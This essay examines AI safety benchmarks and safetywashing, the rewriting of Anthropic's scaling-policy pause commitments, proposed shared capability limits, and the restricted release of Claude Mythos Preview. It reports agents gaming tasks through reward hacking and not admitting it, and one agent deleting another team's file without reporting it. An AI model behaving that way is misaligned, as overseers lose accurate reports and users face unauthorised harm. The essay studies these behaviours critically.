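| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.37 |
| Bias | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
| Calibration | Brier score | 0.96 |
| Calibration | Root mean squared error | 0.20 |
| Flattery | Sycophancy | −0.67 |

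The preference tests measure roughly what RLHF trains a model to do, which is to give answers that people like, and people like clever answers. MT-Bench scores also correlated at 0.80 with the computing power used in training, so a developer could raise its "alignment" score by training a bigger model.

Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The two calibration rows compare the tests with accuracy on one large knowledge test, MMLU, instead of the capability score. They differ so much because the Brier score, where lower is better, mixes two things. If a model has confidence *c* in its answers and is right with probability *p*, its score is

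(*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Only the first term of the Brier score, where lower is better, measures calibration. A weak model that is 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, and scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A stronger model that is 90 per cent confident but right only 80 per cent of the time is overconfident, yet it gets a better score, 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17. Root mean squared calibration error leaves out the second term.

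More capable models also scored higher on tests of ethical knowledge, but not on tests of how models tend to behave. Capability had a correlation of 0.82 with scores on ETHICS, which tests whether models can recognize everyday moral considerations, and about −0.5 with scores on MACHIAVELLI, which measures harmful and power-seeking behavior in text adventure games. Ren and colleagues drew this distinction cautiously because they had found that intuition was poor at predicting which benchmarks would track capability.

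### What a correlation leaves open

Some safety problems shrink as models improve. A model that understands instructions better will misread fewer of them, and its users are safer even if the improvement comes only from greater capability. Ren and colleagues accept this. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a forum post about the study, they argue that safety researchers should leave such problems to people working on capability and focus on those that will persist.

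That advice is sound only if the benchmark captures the danger. In a footnote, adamk and colleagues concede that a test may track capability because it misses the ways a safety property could diverge from capability. For instance, a high score for pleasing people doesn't rule out deception. Greater capability also brings dangers. On a test that rewards models for not knowing things useful for making biological weapons, the correlation with capability was −0.88, so a more capable model can be both more truthful and more dangerous.

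A high correlation can also matter little. Suppose five models score 51, 52, 53, 54 and 55 on a safety test, in exact order of capability. The correlation is a perfect 1, but the most capable model scores only four points higher than the least capable, and a training method that added 20 points would stand out. Ren and colleagues showed this distinction in a diagram, in which a benchmark is open to safetywashing if it has both a high correlation and a steep slope. A commenter called nostalgebraist complained that the method section never explained the slope, and suggested reporting how much scores vary between models. One of the researchers, adamk, agreed that this was a more natural way to put it.

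Another commenter, shash42, objected that the correlations reflect the history of AI as much as the benchmarks. Newer models tend to be more capable, and their developers have also had more safety research to draw on, so capability and safety scores could rise together even if neither caused the other. If developers began removing knowledge of weapons from their best models, the negative correlation for the test of that knowledge could turn positive. Adamk replied that the correlations do depend on the choice of models and don't imply a causal link. That choice was narrow, since eight of the 26 chat models were different sizes of Qwen 1.5 and the main analysis left out closed models such as GPT-4o.

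A high correlation shows that a misleading claim would be easy to make, not that anyone has made one. The study's clearest actual case concerns BBQ, a test of social bias. Some BBQ questions don't give enough information to choose between two people, so a model that picks one may be relying on a stereotype. Others state the answer, and the test's creators included these for contrast. Scores on the questions that state the answer correlated at 0.77 with capability, yet Google DeepMind reported them as a safety measure for its Gemma models. Ren and colleagues call this a mistake and don't show that Google DeepMind meant to mislead. It isn't inversion either, because Google DeepMind did not cite the danger of biased AI as a reason to build more of it.

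### Reviews since 2024

The models in that study are now several generations old, but the problem with BBQ remains. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. They found that accuracy on BBQ agreed more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias test that developers report when they release commercial models.

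Desai and colleagues also found that safety benchmarks on the same stated subject often ranked the models quite differently. A developer could therefore choose the most flattering of several tests and describe it accurately, even if none of them tracked capability. Vague definitions may be part of the reason. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 38 per cent based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard. In 68 per cent, the test was a single exchange with the model, which is very different from using an AI agent that works for hours.

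Poor tests matter more when officials rely on them. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission reviewed about 110 studies. They noted that the EU's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in assessing risk, and they listed safetywashing and companies' use of benchmark scores in marketing among the reasons for caution.

The scoring rule can determine whether safety appears to rise with capability. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined R-Judge in *Safety, or Just Capability?* In this test, a model reads records of what AI agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. About 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7 per cent of the time.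 Its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models.

Across 20 models, F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on the MMLU knowledge test. The share of safe records that a model correctly recognized, calculated from the same answers, had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU. This second correlation was 0.85 when Wang and colleagues had tested nine models, so results from small samples can be misleading.

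A model can also score well on safety because it is less capable. AgentHarm, another test in the study, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails gets credit for being safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that came second from the bottom on a test of graduate-level science, got the best score of the 18 models. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores because filters blocked every harmful prompt before it reached them. The filters protect the public, but the scores don't measure how the models would behave without them.

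### Do the most capable models cheat less?

Newer behavioral tests somewhat support the distinction between what a model knows and what it tends to do. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined AI agents are to take dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a widely used ranking of general ability.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), Gray Swan uses 25 scenarios and repeats each version five times. In one run, an agent supposed to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

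The results below come from Gray Swan and from a report by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026):

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
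| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

This ranking only partly follows capability. Several of the strongest models are near the top, and open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot did badly. But Claude Fable 5.2, which is at least as capable as Astra on general tests, cheated about five times as often as Astra and nearly four times as often as OpenAI's cheaper Sol. The seven models that cheated least are all from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the ranking may also reflect how those two companies train their models.

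Models can also cheat when they understand the task. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the testing organization METR reported that models which cheated showed that they knew users didn't want this, and disavowed cheating when asked. A smarter model might therefore understand the rules better and still break them.

Britain's AI Security Institute found cheating in all five of the OpenAI and Anthropic models it tested on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The rates ranged from 7.8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol cheated slightly more than the older GPT-5.5. The institute thinks cheating depends heavily on training methods and not on capability alone.

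Comparing the same model before and after safety training would be a cleaner test, because it holds most of the model's capability constant. Ren and colleagues mention such comparisons but doubt that a norm of making them would last, because researchers have dropped similar controls before. Outsiders can't make the comparison for a closed model unless the developer gives them both versions.

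## How promises to stop at risk thresholds were rewritten

A test result matters more when a company has promised in advance to act on it. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework, and promised to stop developing and releasing more capable models if the necessary safeguards weren't ready. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organization GovAI. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to stop.

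### How an if-then promise works

Anthropic built its policy on promises that if a model reached a capability threshold, the company would have certain safeguards in place or stop until it did. For example, if a model could help people with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, the company would need both filters to block weapons questions and security to keep thieves from copying the model.

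People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can accept the same rule, because it requires little until a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It defined ASL-2 and the stricter ASL-3 in detail, but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them.

When it announced version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped in 2023 that its staff would work faster on safeguards if they couldn't launch a model without them. It had also hoped that other companies would publish similar policies and compete to improve them, which it called a "race to the top". When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic hoped to use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act as well. It already thought that one company would find some of the later safeguards difficult or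 impossible to achieve alone, and it hoped that governments would be helping by then. The promise to pause therefore covered a stage at which Anthropic doubted it could meet its own conditions.

### From version 1.0 to version 3.4

Anthropic has published nine versions of the policy. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4, from July, as the current one. These are the main changes:

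| Subject | Version 1.0 (2023) | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–2025) | Versions 3.0 to 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic will pause if safeguards aren't ready | Same promise, but temporary measures can fill a gap before ASL-3 | Anthropic promises delay in only two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
| Competitors | Exception for an "extreme emergency" | Exception if a competitor passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Strong safeguards if Anthropic has a clear lead or its competitors have them too |
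| Security | Details for ASL-2 and ASL-3 only | ASL-3 in use from May 2025 | ASL-3 stays; protection against hostile states becomes a recommendation to the industry |
| Automated research | A threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive unaided | A research threshold from 2024, split in two in 2025 | One threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress |

Before 2026, Anthropic called its *Responsible Scaling Policy* "a public commitment" to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. By version 2.2, the policy allowed measures short of a pause. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until they were.

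Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) contains no general promise to pause. After readers questioned the wording, Anthropic explained in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. In the resulting sentence, which is still in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company states that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the policy doesn't cover. Any company can consider pausing, so the sentence gives outsiders little to hold Anthropic to.

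The clause about competitors changed earlier. In version 1.0, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an emergency, for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From version 2.0, in October 2024, it could do so if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic also promised to press the US government for regulation. This was a large change, because competitors with weaker safeguards are much more common than bad actors about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic's changelog describes eleven notable changes in version 2.0 but leaves this one out.

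Williams and Freund explain that before version 3.0, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones. It now begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard a competitor has introduced, if it can do so at a similar cost, but it won't necessarily delay a model to do this.

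Anthropic kept its ASL-3 security standard but weakened its later security promises. The research organization RAND defines five security levels. The fourth is roughly what it would take to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, and Williams and Freund equate it with the ASL-4 standard in Anthropic's old policy. That level now appears only among Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to following alone.

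The threshold for automated research has changed most often. In 2025 Anthropic had a lower threshold, for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and an upper one, for a model that could dramatically speed up AI development. If a model reached the lower threshold, Anthropic promised to make a positive case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Version 3.0 has a single threshold, close to the old upper one, and omits that promise.

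In version 3.4, a model can reach the threshold by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic can also reach it if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the normal rate, meaning two years' progress in one. If computing power and better algorithms together normally make AI training 9 times as effective in a year, doubling the rate would make it 81 times (9 × 9) as effective. Automation must plausibly account for much of the change, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress. Anthropic wouldn't count a case in which AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it by as much, because it wants the threshold to mark the point at which AI begins to improve itself at an increasing rate.

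### Deciding whether a model has crossed

An if-then promise depends on tests that show clearly whether a risk threshold has been crossed. By 2026 Anthropic's models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing didn't show that the risk was high either, because someone who can answer exam questions can't necessarily make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and it had more powerful models by the time such studies ended. It says that it applied the safeguards as a precaution in doubtful cases, but that its own uncertainty made it hard to persuade anyone else to act.

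Automated research was equally hard to judge. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower research threshold, but admitted that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later it released version 3.0 of its policy without that threshold. The timing looks convenient, although Anthropic had already published a report on the risk that the model might commit sabotage, which is much of what it would have had to do if the model had crossed the threshold.

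It was also hard to tell whether Anthropic had crossed the new threshold. In its August risk report, Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which reviewed the research section with access to confidential data, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15. Most of the researchers involved, at both organizations, leaned toward thinking that it hadn't.

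*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR itself estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. A rule with a threshold treats 1.97 and 2 differently, even though the estimate is too uncertain to distinguish them.

On October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward, and on November 2 it added that this had already happened. On November 9, it judged in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model had not met the threshold. The next day, in a filing for its stock market launch, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that the system card and the filing can both be right, since the first concerns a single model and the second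 a trend. But nobody outside Anthropic can check the claim about the trend, because the company withheld forecasts that it thought might help competitors.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether the company's risk assessment is good enough. METR's review shows that outsiders can examine such a decision closely. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the published review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether this affected the findings.

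### The cost of admitting a crossing

A company that judges whether its own models have crossed a risk threshold has a reason to conclude that they haven't. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed one could commit Anthropic to very expensive safeguards or a pause. When the evidence was mixed, it could avoid the expense by waiting for more evidence. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this perverse incentive as one of its reasons for rewriting the policy.

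The November announcement is some evidence that the rewriting worked. Crossing the research threshold now commits Anthropic to ambitious security projects, detailed records of its AI development, systematic alignment assessments and published reports on progress, with outside review. These measures could be useful, but none requires Anthropic to stop. With less to lose, it announced that it had crossed the threshold even though its latest model, taken alone, had not.

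Other explanations are possible, since a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose a risk it knows about. The change also works against the original policy's purpose, which was to make crossing a threshold have consequences. Anthropic can report a crossing more honestly because fewer consequences now follow.

### How promises loosen one another

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI's clause applies only after a release, whereas Anthropic's 2024 clause could apply when a competitor was only about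 to cross a threshold.

Meta built the comparison with other models into its threshold. In its 2025 Frontier AI Framework, Meta promised to stop developing any model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if the company couldn't reduce the risk. A model may no longer meet that condition once a competitor has released a similar one. Meta renamed the document the Advanced AI Scaling Framework in 2026, but the new name is poor evidence of weaker rules, as Anthropic's policy has had "scaling" in its name since 2023.

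Clauses like these can weaken every company's safeguards, even if no company wants to be the least careful. Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar each have safeguards worth 10 points, and each may lower its own to match its weakest competitor's. They can't see one another's safeguards, and each thinks its competitors' are 2 points weaker than they are.

Alder reviews its policy first. It believes Birch and Cedar are at 8, so it goes down to 8. Birch then believes Alder is at 6, so it goes down to 6. Cedar believes Birch is at 4, so it goes down to 4. All three have followed their published policies.

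A promise to stay more careful than competitors slows the decline. If each company stays 1 point above the level it believes its weakest competitor is at, the three go down to 9, 8 and 7. More generally, if companies underestimate one another by *u* points and keep a margin of *m*, each review lowers the weakest safeguards by *u* − *m*. The decline stops when the margin is at least as large as the error, so outside inspection can help just by making companies' estimates of one another more accurate.

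The approach in version 3.0 has a different weakness. Suppose the three companies start at 5, and each promises to go up to 10 once it has strong evidence that the other two have done so. All three may be willing, but they will stay at 5 because each is waiting for the others. To move up together, they need an agreement, a law or an inspector they all trust.

Anthropic promises to delay a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The promise therefore stops applying when a competitor is close behind. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, that is when the leader takes the fewest precautions, provided everyone knows everyone's capability.

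### Anthropic's reasons for the new policy

Anthropic argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It gave up the promise because of something it expected, before it had lost anything by pausing.

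Anthropic had also hoped for more help from governments. By early 2026 governments were paying more attention to competitiveness and economic growth, and the US federal government had made little progress on AI safety. But RAND had concluded that its highest security level, meant to withstand the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

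Anthropic's experience with ASL-3 supports part of this argument. Anthropic says the old policy led it to develop better filters against questions about weapons, and that the burden was reasonable. It also says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. Some governments now require such frameworks by law. So the promise worked while the burden was manageable. But promises matter most when they are hard to keep, and this record doesn't show whether Anthropic would have kept this one under a heavier burden.

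Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause with an offer of more information. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it calls public but not binding. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic met one of these goals in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was to find ways around its own filters for biological and chemical weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it rewards for doing so.

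Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months, which can cover unreleased models that it uses internally. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) listed ways its argument about misaligned models might be wrong. For instance, models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believed, or detect more often that they were being tested. The company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect its mission, must both approve the report if Anthropic goes ahead with a model largely because competitors would create similar risks anyway.

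### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Williams and Freund reacted badly to version 3.0 at first. They worried that without the pause commitment, Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning to the rest of the world. They doubted people would give as much attention to a report that found the risk too high but defended releasing the model anyway.

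They became more positive after studying the policy. They think Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, kept it on paper but used the exception for competitors, or dropped it openly and introduced other measures. They prefer the third, partly because the second would have tempted Anthropic to argue that each model added little risk. They had also always thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

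The second option would have been decoupling, which means keeping a strict policy on the website while making looser decisions inside the company. By rewriting the policy, Anthropic made its words match what it was prepared to do. But it could also have promised a pause of fixed length, say three months, which would have warned of the danger without requiring it to fall behind indefinitely. Williams and Freund suggest other promises it could have made alone, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval for models above a certain capability level. They also think that a company which blames a collective problem should campaign harder for regulation.

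Other critics feel misled. A commenter on *responsible scaling policy v3*, a post on LessWrong, had discussed the policy with Anthropic employees over several years. None had described it as a promise that held only if every other company made a similar one. At most, they had said Anthropic would revise the policy as it learned more. The commenter calls the move from an unconditional promise to a conditional one "massive".

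The history of the exception partly supports this complaint. In 2023 the exception covered only an extreme emergency, so it was reasonable to call the promise unconditional in practice. That description was much less accurate after October 2024, but many people still believed it, and Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic failed to correct them.

Anthropic can reply that it always called the policy a living document. It had also loosened some rules before, after failing to meet them. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some of its tests weren't designed to provide the safety margin the policy required. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. The new version of the policy allowed six months between rounds instead of three and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic explained, plausibly, that hurried tests tend to be worse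 and that nobody knew how to calculate the margin reliably.

Williams and Freund don't accuse Anthropic of releasing a model when its policy at the time required a pause, and Anthropic says it restructured the policy before reaching the higher levels, so in that narrow sense it didn't break its promise. But an if-then promise is useful only if it still applies when its condition is met. If a company can cancel it shortly beforehand, the promise is only a statement of the company's current intentions, which is worth knowing but gives the public much less protection.

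### Did "race to the top" become a reason not to stop?

Anthropic first used the "race to the top" to explain why strict promises would spread. Its chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the phrase means setting an example and letting competition spread it, not "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He asks people who choose Anthropic over another employer because of a responsible practice to tell the company they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, that company usually becomes much more interested in the practice.

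Amodei acknowledges a tension in this plan, because a company's lead gives it more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that people could build it safely.

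The race to the top gives Anthropic a reason to stay near the front, and therefore a reason not to pause. In 2023 the company hoped that its promise to pause would influence others, but by 2026 it feared that it would lose that influence if it kept the promise. Williams and Freund fear that companies that copied Anthropic's promise may now copy its removal without adding the reports.

This nearly reverses Anthropic's earlier argument. The company had offered the danger of advanced AI as a reason to pause when safeguards weren't ready, and it now cites the danger from careless developers as a reason not to promise a pause. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that just before Anthropic's stock market launch, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, condemned the company for racing toward AI that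 can build itself.

It is less clear that the new policy changed what Anthropic does. Anthropic had never paused under the old policy. According to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Amodei announced on November 30, 2026, that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This is a smaller step than pausing development, because a company can still train more capable models and use them internally. But Anthropic took it nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause, which is evidence against treating the withdrawal as proof that it would never slow down.

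### A proposal for shared limits

OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argued for continuing to build AI and for limiting how far superintelligence may surpass people, on the grounds that both should help people stay in control. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they wanted the laboratories to agree on limits and to have safeguards in place before each step beyond them. This proposal repeats the if-then design, but several companies would share the thresholds.

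Shared thresholds need a shared measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A model reads a text in small pieces called tokens and, before each one, assigns probabilities to what might come next. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and there are *N* tokens, then

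loss = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ

perplexity = *e*^loss

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, the same uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely tokens. If the probability rises to one in three, perplexity falls to 3. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a perplexity that companies promise not to go below.

Pachocki published OpenAI's own perplexity figures although they would help competitors see where it stood. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this concern. Perplexity would avoid some of the trouble with Anthropic's thresholds, because two companies that use the same text and method can compare numbers instead of judgments. But it measures skill at prediction and does not show whether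 a model could help make a weapon or run a laboratory's research. A company might also be able to game a perplexity limit, for example by leaving out training material that resembles the test text so that its model scores worse than it should.

Perplexity also leaves out the later stages of training. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, general capability still rose 52 per cent as fast as among the best downloadable models (range 35 to 75 per cent). If the same held for the leading laboratories, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it would, especially if the limit led companies to put all their effort into the later stages.

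In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose instead to limit the effort companies put into making models more capable. Companies would record what they use their computing power for and publish the totals. In their example, a company that agrees to slow down cuts the share of computing power it uses to make models more capable from 66 per cent to 20 per cent, and uses about half to serve customers. Dean and Larsen concede that companies under pressure could cheat the basic version, but estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent.

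On December 4 Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, answered OpenAI in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss an excellent research tool but wrote that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which a complete system would have to make up for. He noted that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. He still published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. As Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal, each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss can't show when a laboratory has reached that point, so the companies would still need another way to judge whether their safeguards were ready.

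## Whether claims of danger work as advertising

When a company keeps a model off the market because it thinks its safeguards aren't ready, explaining why also tells customers and investors that the model is powerful. Unlike a warning about a car's faulty brakes, calling a model "too dangerous to release" makes it look good, because the danger comes from the model working well. A model that can break into computers has to be very good with code, and many businesses pay for that skill.

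Critics of AI companies suspect that some of the companies' warnings are really advertisements. Outsiders can rarely learn a company's motives from public documents, but they can often find out whether its model could do what the company said.

### What outsiders can infer from a withheld model

Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 new models are dangerous, and that companies withhold 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and, through excess caution, 10 per cent of the others. They would then withhold 270 dangerous models and 70 ordinary ones. For someone who knows only that a company has withheld a model, the probability that it is dangerous is 270/340, or about 79 per cent.

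Companies then notice that withholding a model attracts publicity, and they start to withhold 60 per cent of ordinary models too. Now they hold back 270 dangerous models and 420 ordinary ones, so the probability falls to 270/690, or 39 per cent. In general, if *f* is the share of ordinary models that companies withhold,

P(dangerous | withheld) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × *f*)

When *f* reaches 0.9, the probability is 30 per cent, the same as an outsider would have estimated without any announcement. Companies still handle dangerous models as carefully as before, but an honest warning has become harder to believe.

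Independent tests can repair much of this damage. Suppose an outside tester flags 80 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of ordinary ones, whether or not companies have withheld them. Of the 690 withheld models, the tester flags 216 dangerous ones and 42 ordinary ones, so 84 per cent of the withheld models it flags (216 of 258) are dangerous.

Companies are also likely to withhold a smaller share of their ordinary models when withholding costs them more. If an ordinary model would earn $10 million a week and the publicity from withholding it is worth $60 million, the company gains $20 million from a four-week delay but loses $40 million from a ten-week one. A short delay is therefore weaker evidence of danger than a long one.

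The best-known early case dates from February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts that OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages over the rest of the year. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 looks weak today, but nobody could be sure in February what people would do with it, and OpenAI had described the staged release as an experiment. Some of the people behind the announcement later founded Anthropic, which is one reason critics brought up the episode again in 2026.

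### Claude Mythos Preview, from leak to public release

According to Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026), the public first heard of Claude Mythos Preview through a data leak in March 2026. Anthropic announced the model on April 7 in *Project Glasswing* (2026), writing that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a way of using it.

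Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

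Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. These organizations were to find and fix flaws in their systems before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Participants who used up their credits would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

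Anthropic wrote in the announcement that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but that it eventually wanted users to be able to deploy models of this class safely and at scale. The phrase "too dangerous to release" doesn't appear. The announcement also advertised the model's strengths, reporting the highest scores of any model yet on a range of programming tests. Anthropic published a 244-page model card as well. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company had never before published a model card for a model it wasn't selling.

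Withholding the model was consistent with the originators' advice. But Anthropic also called the model's cyber capabilities another reason why the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". Using the danger to argue for staying ahead comes much closer to making a safety idea serve the end it was meant to prevent.

ASIS, an association of security professionals, reported that the Trump administration had not commented a day after the announcement, although Anthropic said it had been discussing the model with US officials. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model and advised organizations to attend to basics such as security updates and access controls. The New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman called the restricted release a "terrifying warning sign". The software developer Simon Willison was calmer but also supported the restriction in *Anthropic's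 Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

On June 1 Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. The next day, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it announced it was adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to the project. The first partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic said it was working as quickly as it could to offer Mythos-level capabilities to everyone. It said this would require highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built yet.

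A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, to the public. Filters block its responses in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. Vetted partners got Claude Mythos 5. Both new models cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, which is twice the price of Opus 4.8 but 40 per cent of what Anthropic had planned to charge for Mythos Preview.

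Restricted access has since become a regular way to offer AI for security work. In September OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest abilities in that area (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). In October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which lets security teams apply for one of three levels of access, and moved the Glasswing members into it.

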